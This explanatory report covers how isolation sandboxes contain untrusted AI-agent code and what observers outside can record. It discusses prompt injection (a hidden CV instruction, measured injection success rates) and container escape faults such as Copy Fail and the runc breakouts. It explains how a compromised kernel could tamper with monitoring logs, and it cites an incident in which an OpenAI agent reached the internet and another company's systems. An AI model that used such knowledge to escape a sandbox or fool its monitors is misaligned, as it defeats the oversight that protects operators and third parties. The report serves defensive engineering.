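# What isolation sandboxes guarantee for untrusted agent code, and what can be seen from outside

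## What a sandbox promises and who can watch it from outside

A sandbox is an environment that runs a program while limiting what the program can reach. Cloud companies use sandboxes to run code from customers they have no particular reason to trust, and AI agents mean that many more people now need to run untrusted code. An agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, install software, run commands and call services over a network, sometimes for hours without human intervention. It has only just written much of the code it runs. A sandbox limits the damage if that code is harmful, but whether anyone can later work out what the code did depends on who was recording and from where.

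### Why agent code counts as untrusted

Nobody reads most of this code before it runs. It includes shell commands that the model proposes, scripts from package registries, build steps and third-party plugins, according to *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a lightweight Linux sandbox. A single task may start such programs dozens of times a minute.

In practice, people asked to approve each command stop looking at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who were not told which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about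 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for that classifier, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But even if such people caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half.

The text that an agent reads can also steer it. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that current models "do not enforce a security boundary" between the two. For example, if a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, an applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may obey. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has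 no direct contact with the AI system but writes something it will later read. For a coding agent, the instruction could be hidden in a web page, a project file or a tool's output. Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by keeping data out of the channel that carries commands. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed because a language model has no separate channel for data.

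Models have become harder to fool. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against the versions current in mid-July 2026. No attempts worked against three Claude models with the classifier on, and an average of 0.09% worked without such safeguards. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 5.83% with a comparable safeguard and 19.03% with full access. The testers had tuned this fixed set of attacks against an older Claude model, so the results are weak evidence of how well the newest one would resist an attacker who keeps adapting to it.

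A sandbox is therefore the second line of defence. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and classifiers lower the likelihood, while a sandbox caps the damage. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes a similar approach, aiming to constrain the impact of manipulation "even if some attacks succeed". *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for Apple computers, takes the bluntest position by treating the agent itself as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whether an injected instruction or the model's own error made it hostile. This assumption is useful for judging a boundary because nobody has to guess why the agent became hostile. Few people seem to act on it, though. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than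 40% of 68 users of coding agents ran them in a sandbox, but the respondents came largely from personal and university networks, so the figure is weak evidence at best.

### Where the boundary sits

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, processes, memory and devices. A program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file or start another program. The host is the machine that runs the sandboxes, and a guest is whatever runs inside a sandbox. A guest may or may not have its own kernel.

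System calls matter for security because a fault in the code that handles them can give the calling program control of the machine. Attackers exploit this kind of fault more often than any other, according to *Security Model*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source sandbox gVisor. The attack surface is everything a hostile program can interact with, and much of sandbox design consists of shrinking it.

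Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products on one Linux machine. They describe each as a stack of four layers: the agent's code on top, then the kernel that answers its calls, then the program that runs the sandbox, and the host's kernel at the bottom. The big differences lie in who answers the calls:

- **Shared kernel.** A Linux container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine. Their system calls go to the host's own kernel.
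- **User-space kernel.** gVisor puts an ordinary program between the guest and the host, and that program answers the calls itself.
- **Separate kernel.** A microVM, such as one that Firecracker runs, is a small virtual machine with a complete kernel inside it. A host program, the virtual machine monitor, emulates the few devices which that kernel can use.

The command that prints the kernel version gave a different result in each type of sandbox. In the container product, it returned the host's version string, 6.8.0-100-generic. In the Firecracker product, it returned the guest kernel's version, 6.1.158. In gVisor, it returned 4.19.0-gvisor, a label for a program that imitates Linux.

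The isolation boundary is the mechanism that must fail before guest code can directly affect the host or another sandbox. A container's boundary is mainly the host kernel. gVisor's is its user-space kernel together with the Linux restrictions around it. A microVM's is the processor's virtualisation hardware and the host software that manages the virtual machine. gVisor's introduction to its security describes virtual machines as "the gold standard of workload isolation", but with heavy use of resources because each one boots a full Linux kernel.

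Operators also choose how much of the agent to put inside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's tests, in which the model and its controlling program stay outside and only the commands go in. SideKernel instead holds the whole coding agent. AISI's arrangement gives the operator a list of every command from the start, kept where the guest code should not be able to reach it. The list records what the agent asked for, but the operator can learn little from a command such as "run this script" about what the script then does.

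### Three promises and their conditions

gVisor (2019) defines the purpose of sandboxing as stopping an untrusted container from attacking or spying on the host's kernel or other processes on the host. This amounts to a promise that code inside the sandbox cannot read data outside it, change anything outside it, or use up the resources that the host and neighbouring sandboxes need.

gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* has names for the corresponding failures. A "HostLeak" lets a guest read host files that the operator never meant it to see. An "Exfil" fault lets it write to host directories outside its allowance, or open network connections when the operator has turned networking off. "HostDoS" and "PeerDoS" faults let it bring down the host or another sandbox (DoS stands for denial of service). Worst is an "Escape", in which the guest runs code of its own on the host and all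 the promises can fail together. The sorting is a little untidy: deletion of a critical host file goes under denial of service, though it is plainly a change to something outside. Code that crashes or corrupts only its own sandbox breaks none of the promises.

These guarantees depend on a threat model, which states what the attacker can do and what the defender trusts. Most threat models for agent sandboxes are similar. The guest code may do anything its privileges allow, and may have administrator rights inside the sandbox, but it does not control the sandbox's settings. The defender trusts a good deal of software. Wang and Zheng trust the host kernel, Sandlock's supervising process and the agent program that starts the sandbox. They exclude kernel vulnerabilities, attackers who already hold privileges on the machine, and side channels, which are leaks through shared hardware, such as differences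 in timing. The claim that the code cannot read outside data therefore assumes that none of the trusted components has a fault the code can exploit. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for a gVisor-based service, likewise states that a flaw in the container runtime or in the host kernel could let a process out of its container.

A smaller attack surface makes such a fault harder to reach but does not show that there are none. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Firecracker's host process may make only 55 kinds of system call, the shortest list among the filters they could read, against 84 for gVisor. Yet they class both of the Firecracker vulnerabilities published in their review period as escapes, and none of gVisor's. These counts are too small to rank the two sandboxes, but they show that the length of the list does not measure the number of faults behind it. A clean record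 can also mislead. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published vulnerabilities for libkrun, a third piece of virtual machine software, but they also found no public programme of automated testing that might have turned some up, and they treat its safety as unmeasured.

Sandbox software relies on something else for resource limits more often than for any other guarantee. gVisor uses cgroups, the Linux facility that limits how much memory and processor time a group of processes may use. If the operator has set no limits and one sandbox starves another of processor time, gVisor's vulnerability policy does not count that as a fault. Sandlock does not use cgroups and tracks memory and processes itself. Wang and Zheng say this is enough for careless code but concede that cgroups are stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

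### Isolation and policy

If an operator makes a host folder available inside a sandbox and the guest reads its files, the gVisor project considers this intended behaviour and assigns no vulnerability number, because the boundary worked and the operator chose to pass those files through it.

A sandbox's protection depends on isolation, which is whether the boundary holds, and on policy, which is the set of files, credentials and network routes that the operator deliberately grants. Even a perfect boundary protects very little if the policy is careless, whatever kind of kernel the sandbox uses. As gVisor's developers write, "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture." For example, Google's documentation warns that an untrusted workload might reach other cloud services or the cluster's metadata (information about the group of machines it runs on), which it could do without leaving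 its container.

Prasakis distinguishes two sandbox boundaries. The "south" boundary faces the host and protects its files and running programs. The "north" boundary faces every other machine and has to protect the data inside the sandbox from theft, as well as protect outsiders from the agent. Prasakis's example of north-side controls failing is the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which an OpenAI agent system got out to the internet and into another company's systems. AISI's testers instead divide the problem into restrictions on tools, the host and the network, of which only the host restrictions are mainly about isolation.

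Good network policy is hard to write. An operator can list the addresses a sandbox may contact, but Wang and Zheng point out that one permitted address can serve both a legitimate interface and an endpoint that an attacker controls, so a useful rule may have to specify the host, method and path of a web request. The access a task needs also changes as it proceeds. For example, installing a software package requires the network, but running the tests afterward usually does not. Sandlock therefore has the kernel enforce the rules that can be fixed in advance, and a supervisor, which must itself be trusted, makes the remaining decisions while the program runs. Sandlock refuses any operation it cannot check safely.

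Some tasks are hard to secure with a single policy. An injected instruction can make an agent leak private data if the agent has access to that data, can communicate outside and reads untrusted text, and a legitimate step may require all three. Wang and Zheng propose splitting such work into stages with different grants, so that the stage reading untrusted text has no network, but somebody still has to design the stages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. This work tempts operators under pressure to grant too much.

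### Five places to record from

In this example, an agent's script performs a harmless task. It reads data.csv, launches a second program (a child process), writes report.txt and sends one encrypted web request (HTTPS). The policy allows all four actions. The cases below describe who sees each one.

An observation point is a place where someone can record effects, and there are five of them. In the table, "egress" means network traffic that leaves a sandbox.

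| Observation point | What does the recording | What it has access to |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | A program running beside the agent's code | File names, commands and their output, as the guest has them |
| The sandbox's own runtime | The software that runs the sandbox | The requests which that software handles |
| The host kernel | A monitoring tool on the host, often using eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel | System calls that reach the host, and the host process that made each one |
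| The network edge | A proxy, firewall or gateway that egress passes through | Destination, time and volume, and sometimes contents |
| A remote service | The server that receives a request | The request itself, and the address or account it came from |

Recording from inside the sandbox gives the fullest account. According to gVisor's *Resource Model*, some file systems exist only within the sandbox, and inspecting its network also requires entering it. But the recorder then runs alongside the untrusted code. If the threat model gives that code full privileges inside the sandbox, an operator cannot treat the record as proof of anything the code might conceal.

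The runtime is better placed to observe the guest because it sits on or behind the boundary and handles some of the guest's requests. Operators can attach probes and trace sessions to a gVisor sandbox and follow its events as they happen, according to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*. Sandlock can pass an event to the program that started it, with the name of the system call, the process, the network destination and, when the guest starts a program, the arguments. How much a runtime can report depends on which requests it handles. A user-space kernel handles requests to open files, which reveal far more about what the guest is doing than the disk reads and writes handled by a virtual machine monitor that emulates a disk.

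Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced system calls to the host kernel while each product ran a light job (printing a line of text) and then a heavy one (loading two large Python libraries), a hundred times each. The container's total rose from 59,705 calls for the light job to 908,163 for the heavy one. Firecracker's total rose only from 15,652 to 16,658, and both jobs produced the same 13 kinds of call. A microVM's guest makes its system calls to its own kernel, so the host trace shows only the calls made by the virtual machine monitor.

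gVisor's total went from 74,592 to about 1.3 million, and here the paper's explanation needs a correction. Andronchik and Lokhmakov write that the guest's calls "all surface" on the host, as they do with a container. By gVisor's own account no system call passes straight through. The user-space kernel answers each one and makes calls of its own where it needs the host's help; a guest's read of a host-backed file, for instance, may lead to a host read. The trace was attached to that user-space kernel, so the large total measures how busy it was. It is not a list of what the script asked for. (The two authors do caution that the totals partly reflect where the trace attaches.)

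A recorder at the network edge can capture an HTTPS request's destination address and approximate size, but not its path or contents, which are encrypted. Sandlock (Wang and Zheng) can inspect HTTPS traffic only if the guest accepts an extra certificate, which lets a local proxy decrypt the traffic on its way out. Without that certificate, Sandlock can apply its policy only to the destination. The remote service can read the full request because the sender encrypted it for that service, but it has no record of which file the data came from or which process sent it.

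The company that serves the language model may be one of these remote services. David C advises organisations to log enough to recognise suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. Such a log can include the agent's stated purpose, which the other recorders don't capture, but it omits effects that were not reported back to the model.

### From a record to an account of one sandbox

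When code in a virtual machine opens data.csv, an observer outside may record that the virtual machine monitor read some blocks from a large disk file. This difference between what an observer records and what the code did is called the semantic gap. To work out which file was opened, the observer needs to know how the guest's file system lays out files on its disk. A guest kernel, as gVisor's developers explain, may also keep data from the disk in its own memory to avoid reading it again. A second read of data.csv might then cause no disk activity on the host, leaving the observer nothing to interpret.

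Even a complete list of events is hard to use until the events are connected. A provenance graph connects them by representing processes, files and network connections as nodes, with a link wherever a process read, wrote or started something. In the example, data.csv would have a link to the script, and the script would have links to its child process, to report.txt and to the remote server's address. An investigator can follow the links backwards from a suspicious report to its inputs, or forwards from a leaked file. The graph shows only possible influence. The script read data.csv before it contacted the server, but the links would be the same whether or not the request contained any of the file's contents.

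Such a graph also has to be tied to the right sandbox. An operator may run the same script in hundreds of sandboxes at once, each with its own data.csv and report.txt, so file names cannot distinguish them. Network addresses cannot either if several sandboxes share one or if a new sandbox takes over an old one's address. Sandbox identity is the identifier or credential used to assign a record to a particular sandbox. An identifier is a label, and a log line that carries it is only as reliable as whatever wrote the label. A credential, such as a signed token, is stronger because the sandbox has to present it and a remote service can check it without access to the host. Neither one establishes which software the sandbox is running. That requires attestation, a signed statement of the software, rooted in hardware or in a service that the reader of the record already trusts.

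## Linux containers, which share the host's kernel

Docker, the software that made containers popular, builds each container from several features of the host's kernel, because Linux has no single "container" feature. When an operator types `docker run`, the command goes to the Docker daemon, a background service on the host. The daemon starts from an image, a package of all the files a program needs apart from the kernel. According to Docker's command reference, it then adds an empty writable layer on top, so the program can change files without altering the image. Finally, opencontainers' *runc*, a command-line program, uses the kernel to set up the container's restrictions and starts the first process.

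From then on, the agent's script is an ordinary process on the host with restrictions around it. Podman and Kubernetes, two other widely used container systems, also use runc by default, according to *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body. Most of what follows therefore applies to them too, although their default settings differ.

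### Five kinds of restriction

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something the kernel would otherwise share across the machine. *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments* (Chandramouli, 2017), a report for the US standards institute NIST, lists file systems, processes, users and networking among the things Linux can divide this way. With its own process namespace, the script can list the child process it started but none of the host's processes. With its own file system namespace, it has a root directory that holds the image's files, and it cannot open a file elsewhere on the host by its path. Namespaces provide most of the protection behind the first two promises, that code cannot read or change anything outside, because the script has no name it can use to refer to those things. Docker cites the code's age as evidence of its quality,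 saying that the kernel had its main namespaces by July 2008 and that large production systems have used them ever since.

Some resources have no namespace. Chandramouli gives devices as an example, and Docker's list of blocked system calls includes two others, the date and time and the kernel's store of cryptographic keys. A container with permission to set the clock would set it for the whole host, so a mechanism other than namespaces has to withhold that permission. Containers on one host can also exchange traffic, even with separate network namespaces, unless the operator restricts it. Docker compares them to physical machines plugged into the same Ethernet switch.

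Control groups, or cgroups, support the third promise, that one sandbox cannot use up what the others need. They can cap memory, processor time, disk traffic and the number of processes. The cap on processes helps if a faulty script keeps starting new ones. Docker points out that cgroups do not keep one container from accessing another's data. The limits are optional in the configuration that runc reads, so a container can start without any, and then the third promise does not hold. Cgroups also measure what each group uses, which gives the operator a rough record of activity, such as a burst of processor time at three in the morning, without extra monitoring.

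Root, the administrator account, traditionally had power over everything on Linux. Capabilities split that power into separate permissions, such as using network ports numbered below 1024. By default, Docker gives a container only a short list of capabilities, so a process running as root inside the container has much less power than root on the host. For instance, it cannot load new code into the kernel or attach another file system. Limiting root supports all three promises indirectly, because a process with root's full power could undo the other restrictions. Docker advises operators to remove any default capabilities a program does not need. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for running agents on Kubernetes that removes all capabilities from sandboxes that run generated code.

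Seccomp, short for secure computing mode, filters system calls. Docker's default filter lists the permitted calls, and any other call returns a "permission denied" error. It blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls, according to Docker's documentation. The blocked calls include ones that restart the host, change the clock or inspect other processes. The container already lacks the capability needed for many of these calls, but the filter adds protection because it blocks a call before the kernel runs the code that would handle it, so the call can't trigger a fault in that code. Docker blocks io_uring, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing data, because attackers could exploit vulnerabilities in it to break out of containers.

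Docker's filter still lets the agent's code make more than 250 system calls, around three times as many as gVisor's process may make to the host. Docker describes the filter as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility". In *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) recommend a tighter list of permitted calls, tailored to the type of application in each container. Such a list is hard to draw up for an agent because nobody knows in advance which programs it will write or install.

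Mandatory access control is a set of rules that the host's administrator sets and that processes in the container should be unable to change. Docker has its own policies for two such systems, AppArmor and SELinux. They can refuse access to a file or a type of network connection after the other checks have allowed it, so they back up the first two promises. Whether a container has this layer depends on the host. Ubuntu and Debian normally use AppArmor, while Fedora and Red Hat's Linux use SELinux, which protects containers only if the Docker daemon runs with an extra option. Docker applies its default AppArmor profile to containers but not to the daemon, which has far more power than any container.

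### One kernel underneath

A single kernel enforces all five restrictions for every container on the host. Podala Narasimha concludes that one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. Docker's security documentation states that the default capabilities and mounts "may provide incomplete isolation", either alone or combined with a kernel vulnerability.

On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed CVE-2026-31431, or "Copy Fail", a fault that had been in Linux since about 2017. Docker (2026) explains that code in a container with default settings could use the fault to become root inside that container. Other containers and the host itself could also read altered file contents, because the fault affected file data that the kernel keeps in memory for the whole host. An attacker needed no special privileges, and none of the default restrictions covered the faulty part of the kernel.

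The exploit became public before many Linux distributions had a patch, so Docker changed its defaults in the meantime. Version 29.4.2 added a block to the seccomp filter, but the block was too broad and broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 removed part of that block and added a narrower rule to the AppArmor and SELinux policies, which take effect deeper inside the kernel. (Docker's seccomp documentation still lists the removed part, so the figure of 44 is approximate.) Hosts with neither system remained only partly protected. Docker calls the kernel patch "the real fix", but Ubuntu still had no patch when Docker published its account on 27 May. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, includes the US cybersecurity agency CISA's assessment that attackers were actively exploiting the fault and that its technical impact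 was total.

The software that builds the container can also fail. In November 2025, the maintainers of runc, which does this job, disclosed three vulnerabilities in it that allowed full breakouts. According to CNCF, an attacker needed some influence over how a container was configured, so the vulnerabilities fall partly outside a threat model in which the operator controls every setting. They still matter to much of the industry because runc is so widely used.

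Docker has published two different assessments of container isolation. Its security documentation describes containers as "by default, quite secure", especially if the processes inside do not run as root. Docker's *Comparing Different Approaches to Sandboxing* (2026), a blog post about agents, rates their isolation as weak and that of microVMs as strong. The post promotes Docker's own microVM product, which is a reason to trust its ratings a little less. The two assessments also assume different attackers. A web server runs code that its owner chose, so an attacker has to take over the server before attacking the container. The usual threat model for agents assumes that the attacker controls the code from the start and can attack the container immediately.

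*Application Container Security Guide* (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017; NIST SP 800-190) recommends countermeasures at six levels: the image, the registry that stores images, the orchestrator that deploys containers, the container itself, the host's operating system and the hardware. For agent code, the operating system is the critical level because it enforces the boundary between containers.

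### Settings that remove the guarantees

Operators can switch most of these protections off, and people who run agents sometimes have practical reasons to do so.

Privileged mode removes the most protection in one step. According to Docker's command-line docs, it enables every capability and disables the default seccomp and AppArmor profiles, among other effects. The container still has its namespaces and cgroups, but the code inside now has privileges that could undo them. Red Hat says the process starts "without any further 'security' lockdown". Operators may be tempted to use privileged mode when an agent needs to build and run its own containers. Docker's post on sandboxing says that running Docker inside a Docker container requires this mode and "dramatically weakens the isolation". An operator should assume that hostile code in a privileged container can reach the host.

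Mounting a host directory gives up less isolation, depending on the directory. Operators ordinarily do this to let a coding agent work on a project, and the first two promises then no longer cover that project's files. If the operator mounts the directory read-only, the agent's code can still read everything in it but cannot change it. Docker also lets an operator share the host's entire file system with a container, and the container can then change any part of that file system.

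The Docker socket is a special file through which programs send commands to the Docker daemon, which runs as root unless the operator has chosen otherwise. Docker warns that only trusted users should control the daemon. If the socket is mounted inside the container, the agent's code gains that control and can request a new container with any level of access, including access to the host's files. The isolation guarantees then no longer hold, even though the original container still has all its restrictions and would pass an inspection that checked only those.

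A cluster administrator can forbid some of these settings. Podala Narasimha recommends running agents under the strictest of Kubernetes's standard security policies, because it rejects privileged containers and mounted host directories, "the most direct paths" from a compromised container to its host.

### What user namespaces and rootless mode restore

By default, root in a Docker container is also root (user 0) to the host's kernel, but with fewer capabilities. A user namespace maps users in the container to different user numbers on the host. The operator specifies the first user number in the container, the first on the host and how many users to map. If these are 0, 100,000 and 65,536, root in the container is user 100,000 on the host, and user 33 in the container is user 100,033. Neither has special rights outside the container, so code that escapes the file system namespace gets only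 the access that the host's ordinary file permissions give to all users.

Docker has supported user namespaces since version 1.10 but leaves them off by default. In the runc maintainers' announcement of the November faults, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, Sarai (2025) strongly recommends that everyone who runs containers use them, and explains that they would have blocked most of the serious consequences of those faults.

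Rootless mode also runs the daemon and runc under an ordinary account. A fault in runc then gives an attacker only the privileges of the user who started it, as the maintainers explain in *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm*, an entry in OSV, a database of faults in open-source software. Rootless mode also limits the harm from privileged mode, since the container's processes cannot exceed that user's rights on the host. This is a large improvement on a shared server, but it may help much less on a developer's laptop, because the developer's own account probably holds the source code, passwords and access keys that an attacker would want.

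Neither measure fixes flaws in the kernel. Any unprivileged process that could reach the faulty component could exploit Copy Fail, so changing a process's user ID would not by itself have prevented this.

### What the host records

Sharing the host's kernel makes a container a weak boundary, but it also makes the code inside easy to observe. The script's system calls go straight to that kernel, and a call to open a file must include the file's name. A monitor in the kernel can therefore record all four effects of the example script as they happen. Podala Narasimha mentions Falco and Tetragon, two tools that use eBPF for this.

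| Effect | What a monitor in the host's kernel can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data.csv | The file's path, the process, the time and the number of bytes | What the script does with the data in its own memory |
| Starts a child process | The program's path, its arguments, and which process started it | Why the script started it |
| Writes report.txt | The file's path, the process, the time and the number of bytes | Which parts of the report came from data.csv |
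| Sends an HTTPS request | The destination's network address and port, and the amount of data | The full web address and the contents |

The last row differs from the others because the script's own software encrypts the request before passing it to the kernel, so a record of the system call holds only encrypted data. The file contents pass through the kernel in readable form, so a monitor could copy them too, though few operators would want to keep that much data. Even if it records no contents, a practical monitor has to select which kinds of event to keep, because one small job can make thousands of system calls, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov's traces showed.

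Containers also make processes and files harder to identify. A process has one ID inside its container, perhaps 7, and another on the host, perhaps 48213, and the same file path can refer to different files in different containers. The monitor needs to store the container's cgroup or namespace identifier with each event, or it may merge the histories of unrelated containers. The provenance system CLARION addresses this problem.

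The other observation points add less for containers than for other sandboxes. runc does little after starting the first process, so unlike gVisor it has no stream of later requests to report. The daemon can report which image it used, which directories it mounted, and when the container started and stopped. These details help an investigator work out which guarantees applied, but not what the script did.

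The agent's code cannot directly reach the host's record, but only while the boundary holds. The kernel that confines the code also supplies the events, so an attacker who takes control of the kernel through a fault like those above could also tamper with the monitoring. Entries that the host has already sent to another machine remain good evidence of what happened up to that point. If the log stayed on the compromised host, all of it is suspect.

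### What survives deletion

A stopped container keeps its writable layer, which deleting the container would remove. According to Docker's command reference, an operator can restart a stopped container with all its changes intact. An investigator can therefore still open report.txt, look for other files the script created and compare the whole layer with the original image. Stopping the container ends its processes, however, so anything that existed only in memory is lost.

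Deleting a container removes its writable layer, including report.txt if the script saved it there. It also removes Docker's default log of what the program printed, though any copy the operator has sent elsewhere remains. The image remains too, but the script didn't change it, so it contains no record of the run. Files in a mounted host directory or a separate storage volume can outlast the container. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend keeping lasting data there, because operators routinely destroy and replace containers instead of updating them.

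Operators have a good security reason to delete agents' containers often. Podala Narasimha recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, since one that persists across users can carry harmful material from one session to the next. But deletion also destroys evidence, sometimes within seconds of the script finishing. The operator then depends on what other observers recorded while the script was running. The host monitor's log can still show that a process in that container opened data.csv, started a child process and wrote report.txt, but it won't include the report's contents unless the monitor copied them. The remote server still has the web request and any data sent with it.

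## gVisor, which answers system calls in a separate program

gVisor answers the script's system calls in the Sentry, a user-space kernel that reimplements Linux in Go. In a container, the host's kernel would answer them. An attacker therefore normally has to break the Sentry before attacking the host, but a monitor in the host's kernel receives the Sentry's system calls instead of the script's.

Google released gVisor as open-source software in 2018, and its developers announced on gVisor's *Blog* in October 2026 that the project was moving to the CNCF. Operators install it as `runsc`, a program that replaces runc under Docker or Kubernetes. The Chinese technology company Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents, according to *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026). Modal, a cloud company that sells sandboxes,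 also relies on gVisor for isolation, according to Amplify Partners' *Behind the scenes of Modal sandboxes*.

### One file read, step by step

When the example script reads data.csv, it makes the same system calls as it would on any Linux machine. gVisor has to catch each call before the host's kernel carries it out. By default it uses a mechanism named Systrap. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) describes how it works. gVisor sets a seccomp filter on the script's process that diverts calls instead of allowing some and blocking others. When the script makes a call, the host's kernel interrupts it and sends the process a signal. A small piece of gVisor code in the same process receives the signal, writes the details of the call into memory shared with the Sentry, and notifies the Sentry to handle it. The script then continues with the Sentry's result as if it had come from Linux.

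On x86 processors, gVisor can shorten this route. Programs usually make a system call with the same two short instructions, and gVisor overwrites them with a jump to its own code. The next time the script reaches that point, it contacts the Sentry directly, without the host's kernel intercepting the call and sending a signal.

For physical machines, gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends a different mechanism, KVM, which uses the processor's virtualisation hardware. Systrap suits virtual machines, which most rented cloud machines are. gVisor's developers no longer support ptrace, an older and slower mechanism. The script behaves the same under Systrap and KVM, but the two depend on different parts of the host's kernel, so they expose the host to different possible faults.

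The Sentry can answer some system calls without making any host calls. For example, when a process requests its own ID, the Sentry looks it up in a table it keeps for the sandbox. Reading a file can involve the host, depending on where the file is.

Suppose the operator has mounted a project folder containing data.csv from the host. A second gVisor process, the Gofer, runs outside the sandbox and has more access to files than the Sentry. The Sentry used to send the Gofer a request for every file operation, which was slow. Since 2023, the default has been Directfs (Ranjan, 2023, *Faster filesystem access with Directfs*). At start-up, the Gofer gives the Sentry a handle to each directory tree the container may use. The Sentry then opens data.csv relative to one of those handles and reads it with ordinary host calls. It has no handle to the rest of the host's file system, and the host's kernel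 does not let it open files through symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another path.

But if the agent created data.csv earlier, inside the container's own root file system, the Sentry can read it without making a host call. *Rootfs Overlay* (Ranjan, 2023) describes how gVisor keeps changes to this file system in a temporary file system inside the Sentry. The contents of all new and changed files go into one large file on the host, which the Sentry maps into its memory. Mapping a file lets a program use its contents as if they were already in memory. The Sentry can also read container images in EROFS, a read-only format, this way, according to gVisor's *Filesystem*.

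### Networking and the filter on the Sentry

The Sentry also contains its own network stack, the code that manages connections and divides data into packets. When the script sends its web request, the Sentry builds the packets and writes them to a virtual network device through a single socket. It receives this socket at start-up because it isn't allowed to open host sockets. Reading and writing packets uses at most three kinds of host call, according to gVisor (2020). Operators can use the host's network stack instead for speed, but gVisor's *Networking* warns that this weakens isolation. They can also turn off external networking, or use an experimental option that passes the packets to an outside proxy, which then has to do any filtering.

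gVisor's developers assume that an attacker may take over the Sentry, so they restrict it as well. It runs with few privileges and an empty view of the host's file system, and the host's kernel checks every call it makes against a seccomp filter. Perot (2024), in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*, calls this filter the second layer of defence against escapes and notes that it slows legitimate calls too. In 2019, gVisor's developers counted 53 host calls that the Sentry needed without networking and another 15 with it. The Sentry implemented 237 of Linux's roughly 350 calls at the time, so a sandboxed program could use far more of Linux than the Sentry could use of the host. If the Sentry tries a call outside its list, the host blocks the call and kills the sandbox.

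The total of 68 is from before Directfs, which required additional calls. The current list also depends on the operator's settings, since the code documented in gVisor's *package config* builds the rules from a set of options. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 84 in 2026, which is consistent with the added calls, although they may have counted differently.

With Directfs, Ranjan explains, the Sentry needs permission to open files and the Gofer's power to override ordinary file permissions. The 2019 account's claim that the Sentry "can't even open a file!" is therefore no longer true by default. gVisor now relies less on the call filter and more on Linux's file system isolation, the same kind of protection that containers use. Operators can restore the stricter filter by turning Directfs off. In Ranjan's tests, Directfs cut the running time of realistic workloads by 12%, a gain that an operator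 who expects hostile code might reasonably give up.

### What the security model promises

gVisor's published security model has a fairly narrow aim, which is to reduce the danger from faults that an attacker can exploit through system calls. The Sentry has a separate implementation of every call it supports, which is unlikely to contain the same faults as Linux's. Privileges inside the sandbox also apply only to the Sentry's version of the machine. Permission to set the clock, for instance, changes only the sandbox's clock.

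According to gVisor's introduction to its security, an attacker would need to exploit both the Sentry and the host's Linux kernel, which share no code, to break out. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in kernels written in C, and the developers test it continuously with automatically generated inputs. Needing two exploits makes a full escape harder than it is from a container. But an attacker who has taken over only the Sentry can already use every file and network route that the operator granted to the sandbox, and controls the software that reports what the sandbox is doing.

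gVisor generally does not protect against side channels in the hardware, because the guest's ordinary instructions run directly on the processor. Operators have to rely on the host's kernel, firmware and hardware for that protection. A bug in the software that launches containers could start one without gVisor. The part of the host's kernel that the Sentry uses may also have bugs. An attacker inside the sandbox can use anything the operator has given the sandbox access to, so the developers advise running different customers' workloads in different sandboxes.

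gVisor leaves resource limits to cgroups, and sandboxes can still slow each other down through the host's kernel. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured this with one program doing memory work while up to seven others, added at ten-minute intervals, put the machine's memory under load. Under gVisor the first program slowed as its neighbours arrived. Both they and it needed the same lock in the host's memory allocator, and only one task can hold a lock at a time. Programs under runc slowed too. Firecracker had a slow start but was then unaffected by its neighbours. The Sentry replaces the host's system call interface, but the memory it hands out still comes from the host.

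### Programs that fail and calls that slow down

The Sentry has to imitate Linux closely enough to run ordinary software, and an agent may install almost anything. Tan and colleagues at Tencent tested this by running 74,379 programming tasks under both gVisor and runc. Before any fixes, 85.18% of the tasks passed under gVisor and 86.78% under runc. After the fixes, gVisor's rate rose to 86.91%. They conclude that replacing runc with gVisor reduces correctness very little, if at all.

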